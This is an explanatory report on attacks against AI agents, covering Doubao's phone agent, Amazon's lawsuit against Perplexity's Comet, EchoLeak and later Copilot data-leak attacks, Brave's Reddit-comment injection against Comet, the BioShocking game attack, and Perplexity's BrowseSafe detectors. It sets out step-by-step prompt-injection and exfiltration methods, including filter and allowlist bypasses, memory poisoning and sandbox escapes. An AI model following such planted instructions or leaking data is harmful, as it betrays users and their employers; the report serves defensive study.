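ByteDance replied that Doubao operated apps only when the user had authorised it and given it a task, and that the user had to take over for payments and identity checks. It also said that it did not store screen contents in the cloud or use them for training. But in a video that spread widely before it was removed, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. The video suggests that information the assistant had read on the phone could leave it, though it doesn't show that ByteDance used the balance for anything.

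ByteDance soon disabled Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. It then stopped the assistant from handling banking and payments, playing competitive games, and earning rewards through repeated use of an app. The last two restrictions were more about fairness than data security, since an assistant that can run all night could collect rewards meant for people.

### Regulators and the second phone

Chinese regulators did not intervene at first. Sacks's industry contacts in Beijing told her that officials were watching how people used the phone before deciding what to do.

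On 15 July 2026 China's internet regulator announced that seven AI services running on phones, including the Nubia phone's Doubao model and Apple Intelligence, had completed the required registration. The regulator's Beijing office announced the Doubao assistant's own registration the same day, according to Huxiu's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026). Registration allows a company to offer an AI service to the public but does not require WeChat or a bank to accept that service in its app.

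Nubia presented its second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, the next day. The phone received network approval on 1 September and went on sale later that month at a starting price of 5,999 yuan, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). A former ByteDance employee told Huxiu that the first production run was 300,000 to 500,000 phones, at least ten times the original batch.

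ByteDance has become more cautious about letting the assistant operate apps. The consumer version of 14 September can answer questions about the screen and search the phone's photos, messages and notes, but operating other apps is still a beta feature. That feature now combines simulated taps with "supported tools", according to Ma (2026) in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*.

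Other phones have used accessibility services instead of a system permission. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs and operate the screen without notifying the user. Some phones switched the accessibility service off when a task ended, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a taxi, so the agent kept access it no longer needed.

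### Tapping the screen or calling functions

A phone agent can also work without touching the screen, by calling functions that each app's developer has chosen to offer. Apple's system for this is App Intents. The developer of a messaging app might define a "send message" action that takes a recipient and a text, and Siri or Apple's Shortcuts app can then request it. Google's equivalent for Android is AppFunctions. Android lets system-level assistants, but not ordinary apps, call these functions.

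Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find a cheap kettle, and a dishonest seller has hidden instructions in a product description. If the assistant works by tapping the screen and the model follows those instructions, the seller can use it to reach almost anything Alice can reach on her phone. For example, the assistant can open her messages, copy a login code and paste it into a chat with the seller.

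If the assistant can only call functions, the attacker can reach only what developers have exposed. The shopping app may have a function for searching products, and the messaging app may have one for sending messages but none for reading them. The model then cannot obtain the login code, although it could still send a fraudulent message to Alice's friends. The protection depends on which functions the assistant can combine. If the messaging app also has a function for reading messages, the theft becomes possible again.

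Functions also give developers more control over an agent's requests. A function call identifies the request as coming from software, and the app's own code can refuse it or require confirmation, regardless of what the model has read. When an agent operates an app by tapping, the app receives only screen touches, and an agent that can press "Pay" can usually press "Confirm" too. Checks that require something the agent lacks, such as a fingerprint, still work.

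The disadvantage is that the assistant can do only what developers allow. Many developers hesitate to open their apps to assistants because they could lose data, visitors and advertising revenue. Sacks notes that the Chinese map app Gaode and ByteDance's office suite Feishu support MCP, but Meituan, which sells tickets and takes restaurant bookings, does not. An assistant limited to the functions developers provide might find the way to a theatre but be unable to buy the ticket, while an agent that taps the screen could do both, even if Meituan objected.

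Google uses both methods. In February 2026 it announced AppFunctions integrations and a beta feature that lets its Gemini assistant operate the screens of selected food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps on some Pixel and Samsung phones. The user can watch and take over, and Gemini asks before completing a purchase. Because the feature is limited to selected apps, an attacker can't reach the user's banking app through it. Apple has built its assistant's app actions around App Intents.

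In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Gemini, an assistant that works through functions, by hiding instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation, and the researchers could make it switch on a boiler, open motorised windows or start a Zoom video call on the victim's phone. Gemini did all this through connections that Google had deliberately provided. Google added defences, including more confirmation requests, after the researchers reported the problem.

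### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An American court has considered a similar dispute over shopping agents. Comet, the agentic browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step on the page.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

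In a letter sent shortly before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon said that hiding the agent made those risks harder to manage. It also complained that Comet didn't offer shoppers the option to add products to an existing delivery.

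Perplexity answered that login details stay on the user's computer and that people have the right to choose their own assistant. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

The main legal question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court held that Facebook could shut out Power Ventures even though users had given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before.

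On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably win because a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's own. Perplexity appealed, arguing that this reading would let platforms use a criminal law against competing software that their users had chosen to install.

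The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Only the browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon's servers. The user is therefore the person who "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant's help. The assistant cannot be the intruder either, because the law concerns access by a person. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

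The decision covers only the meaning of "access" in this law and the way Comet works with Amazon. Perplexity could still be liable on other grounds, and an agent that contacts a shop from its maker's own servers might be treated differently.

That distinction matters in law but makes little difference to security, because a model that follows instructions on a malicious web page can misuse Alice's Amazon account whether the browser runs on her laptop or in a data centre. Researchers have repeatedly manipulated Comet in this way.

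Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

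Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions the shoppers had accepted. Amazon's technical objections were that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage but "has no visibility into" them.

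### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Companies that refuse agents usually give security and commercial reasons together. A bank has a security reason if it cannot distinguish its customer from software, and so does a shop if it does not know where an agent's maker keeps passwords. These problems would exist even if the agent's maker did not compete with anyone.

Other complaints concern income. Agents skip Amazon's personalised pages. They also view advertisements without being potential buyers, and Amazon argued that it has to filter out those views before charging advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a feature, Buy For Me, that buys from other companies' shops. In China, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite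 out of someone else's cake".

Amazon asks for more than security. If security were its only concern, it should accept an agent that identified itself and protected passwords properly. But its spokesperson said agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", which would let a shop exclude even a safe agent. This also helps explain why Perplexity would not identify its assistant, since the label that would help Amazon detect fraud would also let it shut out a competitor.

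Alipay restricted the Doubao phone but has also opened a portal through which agents can order food and use financial services. The portal has a security advantage because Alipay can check and limit what agents do there, but it also lets Alipay keep control of the customer.

### Whose permission counts

Users have a strong claim to decide who helps them with their own accounts. A person may ask a friend to order their groceries, and the Ninth Circuit took a roughly similar view of Comet, treating it as help with something the user was entitled to do. The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court on the grounds that users operate the tool.

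But Alice's permission covers only what she asked for. If content on a product page causes her agent to disclose her address, neither she nor Amazon has agreed to that. If the agent transfers money, a bank may have to bear the loss. Services therefore have good reason to set conditions for agents, such as identifying themselves, keeping to spending limits and passing a fresh check before payment. These conditions would reduce the damage from a manipulated agent without letting the service decide which assistant Alice uses.

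Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar, proposes that consent should change as an agent's use of data changes, but warns that pop-ups become ineffective when there are too many, so asking users more often is not a complete answer.

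## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for businesses that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the services it searches, unlike Doubao and Comet, which operated apps and shops whose owners had not agreed to it. But in June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which one email to an employee could have made Copilot send the company's private data to the attacker, even if the employee never opened the email.

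### How Copilot answers a question

Copilot's model was not trained on a company's internal documents, so Copilot searches them when someone asks a question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If Alice asks how much parental leave she can take, Copilot searches her mailbox, her stored files, her Teams chats and the company's internal SharePoint sites. It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to write its answer.

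Copilot retrieves only what Alice is allowed to read. This stops her from using it to look through the payroll files, but it does not keep out text written by outsiders, because anyone who knows her address can email her. The context for her question might therefore contain the company's leave policy, a private message from her manager and an email from a stranger.

Only employees can log in to Copilot, so an outsider cannot directly ask it for the manager's message. The outsider has to get their instructions into the context Copilot uses to answer one of Alice's questions.

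### How the attack worked

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers built the attack and which of Microsoft's defences it got past.

The first was a detector, a set of classifiers that Microsoft used to screen content for cross-prompt injection before it reached the model. Aim evaded it by addressing the instructions to the person receiving the email and never mentioning AI or Copilot. A better detector might have caught this email, but keeping outside email away from Copilot would have been more reliable. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page mentions that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would have stopped the attack at the start, but Copilot could then no longer help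 Alice with messages from customers.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email when Alice asked about something else. RAG systems often split long documents into pieces and search the pieces separately. Aim wrote a long email with sections on topics employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put the instructions in every section. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". A question about parental leave could then bring up the attacker's section on leave alongside the real policy.

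Aim also tried a subtler method on an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors. Changing a few characters in a passage could make the old and new vectors less similar than those of two unrelated topics. An attacker might use such variants to make one message match many different searches, and the language model could still understand every variant. Aim did not use this method against Copilot because it did not know how Copilot's search worked.

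None of Microsoft's defences addressed this stage. Copilot could have excluded outsiders' emails from its results unless the user asked about them, so that it would answer a question about company policy using only company documents.

The email now in the model's context contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was a confused deputy because it relied on the model to keep the stranger's instructions away from Alice's data. Information-flow control could have stopped the attack at this step by preventing an outsider's text from controlling where private data goes.

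The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and the documents it had just retrieved. The sensitivity of that data depended on what Alice had asked, so a question about a planned acquisition would have exposed more than a question about parental leave. The email also contained an instruction to its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot left the email out of its list of sources, and Alice would have had little reason to suspect it.

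### From a link to an image

The attacker still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a notation for formatting text and adding links. Microsoft had anticipated that a link could carry stolen data in its address, so Copilot removed external links before displaying an answer. But Markdown also allows a link's address to go on a separate line, like a footnote, and the filter did not recognise links written that way.

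Alice would still have had to click the link, so Aim made the model produce an image in the same footnote notation. A browser requests an image without a click. The filter would have caught both versions if it had interpreted Markdown the same way as the software that displays it. Copilot could also have refused to load any image from an address the model had written.

Copilot's web page had one more defence, a Content Security Policy (CSP), which limits which servers the browser can load content from. The policy didn't allow images from the attacker's server, but it did allow them from many Microsoft domains, so Aim searched those domains for a service that would forward a request to the attacker. It found one in SharePoint, but this worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams that needed no invitation.

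Alice's browser would request the image from Teams, as the policy allowed. The Teams server would then contact the attacker's address, which was contained in the request. A CSP controls only the browser, so it could not prevent this. Microsoft could have stopped the attack by blocking the Teams service from contacting unknown servers, or by removing it from the policy's list of allowed sources.

### Severity and fix

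Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click". Alice did have to use Copilot, but *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the attack, assumes only that the victim uses it occasionally.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim gave its severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both that score and a score of 7.5, or high, under version 3.1 of the scoring system. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to do anything. Neither the catalogue's description nor Aim's disclosure explains which stages Microsoft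 changed.

Leaking data through an image address was already a known technique. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it to Microsoft in 2023, when it affected Bing Chat, and Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, according to his Embrace The Red post *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of such attacks. Aim's main addition was removing the need for the victim to direct the assistant to the malicious content.

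### What detectors and spotlighting can do

A detector has to judge an email by its text, and office email is full of instructions. A supplier might ask Alice to confirm an order number and copy in the finance department, and she might want Copilot's help. Ravia argues that this makes an email like Aim's inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible. Developers also have few good collections of real attacks to train a detector on, and attackers can vary the topic, tone and language of their emails.

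A stricter detector also blocks more legitimate email. If a company receives 100,000 harmless emails a day, a detector that flags 1% of them will hide 1,000 a day from Copilot.

Spotlighting leaves the email in the model's context but marks it as untrusted. Software can place markers before and after the text, insert an unusual character between the words, or encode the whole passage. The developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

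Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested the technique on OpenAI's GPT models in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). It reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the models' normal work. Marking only the beginning and end of the email is the weakest version, because an attacker who knows the markers can insert a false end marker and follow it with text that seems to come from someone else. Repeating a character throughout the email is harder to get around. Encoding the email separates it most clearly from other text, but less capable models make mistakes when reading encoded text.

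A 2% success rate can still be useful to an attacker, because emails cost almost nothing to send. At that rate, if Copilot retrieved a malicious email for 1,000 employees, about 20 would lose data. The real rate could be higher if attackers adapted to the defence. The defence also depends on the model acting on the marking, and Ye and colleagues' experiments with role labels suggest that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

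Both techniques reduce the number of attacks that reach the later stages, so they are worth having. But they are probabilistic, and Copilot can access so much private data that even occasional failures are serious.

### The font and the search link

Rehberger found another way to get data out of Copilot in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026. In his demonstration, the instructions were in a Word document that someone had shared with the victim. The victim opened it and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then searched the mailbox for an email containing a code and displayed a small web page that loaded a font from Rehberger's server. The font's address contained the text of the email, so loading the font sent the text to the server.

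Microsoft had blocked ordinary images in these pages, but its policy for fonts was less strict. The page was also supposed to stay hidden until the user chose to preview it, but Copilot opened the preview because the injected text included an instruction to do so. This attack made Copilot search for the email the attacker wanted, whereas EchoLeak depended on what the user's question had already brought into the context.

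Rehberger also got Copilot to save malicious instructions in its long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations. In one demonstration, a user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and answered a question at the end of Copilot's summary. After that, whenever the user pasted in a password, Copilot sent it to Rehberger's server. Blocking the route by which data left Copilot would stop the theft but leave the malicious instructions in memory, so the two problems needed separate fixes. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025.

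In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes a one-click attack on Copilot's search page. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the search text in the link as a request and searched the victim's email. This is closer to cross-site request forgery than to EchoLeak, because the link makes the victim's browser submit the attacker's request, and Copilot doesn't have to retrieve a malicious email.

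The rest of the attack resembled EchoLeak. Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained the title of an email, which might include a login code. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, a permitted domain, whose image-search feature fetched the address on the attacker's server.

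Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and labelled it critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### ReLeak, by the EchoLeak team

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research team returned to Copilot the following year. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attacks. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email and waits for Copilot to retrieve it while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack sent the data out.

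In the first attack, Copilot put private data in an image address, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. Varonis had published a way to leak data through Bing weeks before Cato began reporting its findings in late July. Microsoft did not fix the leak used in the first attack until 15 November.

In the second attack, Copilot created and saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with private data in a link. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and sent the data out. A filter on Copilot's answers would not necessarily check such a file, and a browser's CSP cannot control requests from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November.

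The third attack used the sandbox in which Copilot runs Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft had designed the sandbox without network access, but the researchers got around this and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and fixed it on 17 September.

Cato says Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. It knows of no affected customers, but complains that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

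Other researchers have broken out of Copilot's sandboxes. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an escape that began with a malicious document and let an attacker send Copilot a series of requests and read its replies. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports that a malicious "Skill" in Copilot Cowork, a related Microsoft agent, could fetch commands from an attacker's server and send back emails and files.

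These attacks used different bugs, but all depended on Willison's three conditions for data theft. ReLeak is the closest to EchoLeak, because it began in the same way and needed only new ways to send data out. SearchLeak began differently but ended in much the same way.

### Whether closing the exits is enough

Blocking the channels through which data can leave does help, because it removes one of those three conditions. Rehberger considers this the only one that a company can realistically control. Copilot would lose most of its value without access to private data, and people need it to read documents and emails from outside.

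Microsoft has mostly closed routes for leaking data only after researchers found them, and it has also added features that created new ones. An assistant that can display web pages, create files and run code has more ways to leak data than one that can only write text. Researchers' reports show that the EchoLeak fix left other routes open, but they cannot show how many attempts Microsoft's defences stopped, because researchers publish the attacks that work.

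Lists of permitted domains are particularly weak when they include services that fetch addresses supplied by someone else, and both Teams and Bing fetched such addresses. Varonis recommends checking every permitted domain for such services, but Copilot appears in many Microsoft products, and Rehberger found that their lists differed. Individual employees seemed to have added some of the domains.

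Google and OpenAI have tried a more general restriction. Rehberger says their assistants check addresses against a search index and automatically open only those already public. An address containing Alice's login code would not be in the index, so the assistant would not open it automatically. As of his talk in 2026, he did not think Copilot had a similar check.

He warns that attackers can still use public pages to leak small amounts of data. An attacker could publish 100 ordinary pages numbered 00 to 99 and wait for the search engine to index them. An assistant that opened three of them in order could reveal a six-digit code to the attacker without putting it in any address. Stealing a long document this way would take far more requests, so a limit on visits could prevent it. The check therefore still reduces the damage considerably.

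Microsoft could go further and block all outgoing requests by default, whether they come from the browser, the code sandbox or the software that processes files. Each new feature would then need explicit permission to contact an outside server. This would be safer than trying to recognise dangerous links, though the ReLeak sandbox attack shows that a network block can contain mistakes. It also wouldn't stop attacks that don't need to send data out, such as the false memories or a misleading answer about which bank account to pay.

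For those, Microsoft would have to limit what an outsider's text can influence. Copilot could read a stranger's email separately from Alice's private files and combine the two only when her request required it. A question about parental leave wouldn't require the stranger's email. But if Alice asked Copilot to answer a customer's complaint using the company's internal records, Copilot would have to read both together, and Microsoft would still need to control what the customer's text could make it do.

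## Perplexity Comet and web pages that give orders to the browser's assistant

EchoLeak could work only if Copilot happened to retrieve the attacker's email. In an agentic browser, users can expose the assistant to an attacker's text just by opening a page and asking about it. Comet, the Perplexity browser in Amazon's lawsuit, has a sidebar assistant that can read the open page, visit other sites, and click and type there as the logged-in user. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a single Reddit comment could make this assistant give an attacker access to a user's account.

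### The Reddit comment

Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack in *Agentic Browser Security*. Suppose Alice opens a Reddit discussion in Comet. The attacker has posted a comment there and put instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Alice doesn't click on it, but she presses the button that summarises the page. Comet then sends its model text from the page, including the covered part, and the assistant carries out the attacker's instructions:

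1. It opens Alice's account page at Perplexity and reads her email address.
2. It goes to Perplexity's login page and enters the address, so that Perplexity emails her a one-time code. Alice is already logged in, which would normally get in the way, so the instructions use the address "perplexity.ai." with a dot at the end. The browser treats this as a different host, where her login doesn't apply.
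3. It opens Gmail, where Alice is also logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts her email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker reads the reply and can take over Alice's Perplexity account. She does nothing after pressing the button.

A one-time code sent by email protects an account only if nobody but the owner can read the mailbox. Comet's assistant could also read the mailbox, and it was following a stranger's instructions. The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because no code from Reddit ran inside Gmail.

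The attack also sent the data out through Reddit, the site Alice was already using, and the attacker only needed to be able to post a comment there. Blocking requests to unknown servers could have stopped EchoLeak, but a list of approved sites could have included every site in this attack.

### Why the first fix was incomplete

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later, but Brave retested Comet the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the attack seemed to have stopped working, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. After further tests, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped attacks of this kind, and reported the problem again.

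Chaikin and Sahib did not publish the technical details of what the first fix missed, but they did identify the underlying cause. Comet gave the model text from the page without distinguishing it from the user's request, and blocking one version of the attack does not change that. They argued that separating the page text from the request would not be enough either, because a model that has read both may still produce an unsafe action.

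Perplexity knew about the problem before it launched Comet. It hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser, and in April 2025 the testers showed that a web page could steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes pages that imitated security checks, system messages or requests from the user. Several contained instructions for the assistant to fetch another page from the attacker's site, which then redirected the assistant to Gmail.

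Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity may well have closed those gaps, but three months after the demonstration, Brave reached Gmail through the same summary feature.

The audit also showed why such fixes are hard to test. One fake warning worked when it contained accidental spelling mistakes, but once the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised it as fraudulent and ignored it. If such a small change can decide whether an attack succeeds, a vendor that retests the original text learns little about the variants an attacker might try.

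Brave recommended keeping the user's request apart from the page, checking each proposed action against that request, and asking the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. It also recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. This last measure would have been the most reliable against the Reddit attack, because summarising a discussion doesn't require access to a mailbox. Without that access, the summary feature couldn't open Gmail, whatever the model had read. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

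### Text that only the model can read

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that attackers could use this feature to inject instructions. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model as if it were part of the user's question. Brave reported the flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

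The same post describes a flaw in another agentic browser, Fellou, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible text on the page. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to the attacker's site, not to summarise it, because Fellou sent the page to its model on arrival. A Fellou user who asked to visit a strange page therefore couldn't keep it from the model by choosing not to summarise it, as a Comet user could.

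When a model can read images, attackers can hide text in them as well as in a page's code. A filter can search the code for text hidden in places such as programmers' comments or invisible form fields, but it can't find text in an image, which exists only as pixels until the browser recognises the letters. The recognition software may be better than people at picking out faint letters.

An image may be able to manipulate an agent without containing any words. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity, cites two experiments. In one, researchers altered the pixels of a web page so that a screenshot of it steered the agent towards a chosen action. In the other, an imperceptible change to a product's picture made a shopping agent favour that product. A detector that looks for suspicious sentences would find nothing in either image.

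### Taking control without fooling the model

All these attacks work by getting a model to read something. But the browser needs a channel that carries the model's commands from the maker's servers, and an attacker who takes over that channel can bypass the model. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, which Yashar and Shelev wrote for the security company Varonis in April 2026, compares these channels in four products.

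Comet comes with its own browser extensions, which users cannot remove through the normal settings. One of them has permission to use Chromium's debugging tools, which let it click, type and scroll on any page. The extension accepts commands from web pages on a short list of domains, including perplexity.ai. ChatGPT Atlas runs its main application separately from the Chromium engine that loads web pages, but it also lets approved OpenAI domains send commands to the engine.

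Microsoft's Edge displays the Copilot website in an iframe inside a privileged browser page. That page acts on messages only from copilot.microsoft.com. Brave's assistant, Leo, loads its interface from files on the user's computer, so an attacker has no remote website to take over. Yashar and Shelev classed Edge's Copilot and Leo as assistants that could not yet carry out long tasks on their own.

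Trusting a domain is dangerous if an attacker can run code on it. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a common flaw that lets an attacker run code as if it were part of the website. The same-origin policy normally limits the damage to that website. But an XSS flaw on a domain that Comet trusts could give the attacker control of the agent's tools, and through them access to every site the user is logged into. Yashar and Shelev also used Comet's page-reading tool to open a file stored on the computer.

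For Edge, they imitated the Copilot domain to simulate an attacker who had taken it over. They could then repeatedly read whatever page the user had open, and they copied the contents of a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They also made Edge open another website. Copilot had refused to do this when they asked in the chat, but it was still able to because the tool for doing it was still there.

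The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled a trusted domain. They did not find an XSS flaw on Microsoft's site, so their work shows how much damage such a flaw would do rather than how likely one is. XSS is also an ordinary software bug, which developers can fix for good.

Comet did well in one test, which used requests contained in a link. Perplexity accepts these requests, as the Copilot search page did in the SearchLeak attack, but Comet turns off the agent's tools when a request arrives this way, and Yashar and Shelev could not get around the restriction. They influenced Comet by putting instructions in a page's title, but Perplexity fixed that before they finished their research.

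### BioShocking, an attack disguised as a game

In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published an attack on six agentic products. It named the attack BioShocking after the video game BioShock, whose main character has been brainwashed into believing a false reality.

Researchers at LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The user asks the agent to play. Once the agent works out that wrong answers win, the page asks it to open another address on the same site and copy the text it finds. That address redirects to the user's GitHub repository, where the agent copies login credentials for a server, which it then submits as part of the game. LayerX ran this in a test environment, with credentials it had placed in a plain text file.

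All six products leaked them. LayerX lists the makers' responses:

| Product | Reported to the maker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Report closed without a fix |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |

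LayerX argues that the agents ignored their safety rules because they had come to treat the situation as fiction. This is possible, but the company published no comparison test without the game. Trail of Bits had used the same kind of redirect to reach Gmail with no game involved, so the redirect may explain much of the attack's success. LayerX also gives no success rates, so its results show that each product could leak credentials, but not which was the safest.

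The attack exposes a weakness in training agents to ignore instructions on web pages. Alice asked the agent to play a game, which it can't do without following the game's rules. But the browser can detect that a link on a puzzle site has led to GitHub, regardless of how the model interprets it. The browser could then stop and ask Alice whether the agent may read her repository. LayerX recommends this kind of confirmation, along with limits on which accounts the agent can use.

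Most of these researchers work for companies with something to sell. Brave was developing its own browsing agent when it examined Comet. Varonis sells data security, and LayerX, which Akamai has acquired, sells protection for AI browsers. Such companies gain publicity from attacks that work and have little reason to report those that fail. The findings are more than marketing, though, because the Trail of Bits audit, which Perplexity paid for, had already found the same basic weakness.

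### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector

Perplexity's main public response was BrowseSafe, which it released in November 2025. It consists of a detector for prompt injections in web pages and a benchmark for testing such detectors. Perplexity made both freely available, so others could use and test them.

Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks were too easy, because most of their attacks were single lines of text. Real web pages are long, messy and full of harmless text that resembles a command, such as "click here to continue". The researchers therefore built 14,719 realistic pages, based on a sample of what a working browser agent had read, and added harmless distractions to both the safe and the malicious ones. According to The Decoder, three harmless passages that looked like prompts reduced detectors' accuracy from 90% to 81%.

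In Perplexity's design, the browser treats all web content as untrusted, and a small, fast model checks it before the agent acts on it. If that model is unsure, a larger, slower one takes over. Perplexity uses the borderline cases for further training.

A month later, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025), in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, reported that 36% of their attacks got past the detector. They worked for Lasso, which also sells AI security. The detector was especially poor at recognising instructions written in a code, such as Pig Latin or the alphabet that pilots use to spell words over the radio.

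Lasso tested the small detector without the larger model or an agent behind it. Lasso counted an attack as successful if the detector marked it as safe, so the 36% is not an attack success rate against Comet. An agent might have failed to decode the instructions or refused to follow them. The test still applies to developers who use the free detector as their only protection, the situation Lasso set out to imitate.

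### What BrowseSafe++ found

In October 2026, researchers from Perplexity and two American universities published *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark built from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with about 1.15 million candidates, most of them flagged by an automatic filter. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models vote on the rest and kept about 58,000 pages that seemed to contain a real injection. People other than researchers are therefore now putting prompt injections on web pages.

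The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the pairs contain injections from this collection. The two pages in a pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector cannot score well by learning, for example, that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of website.

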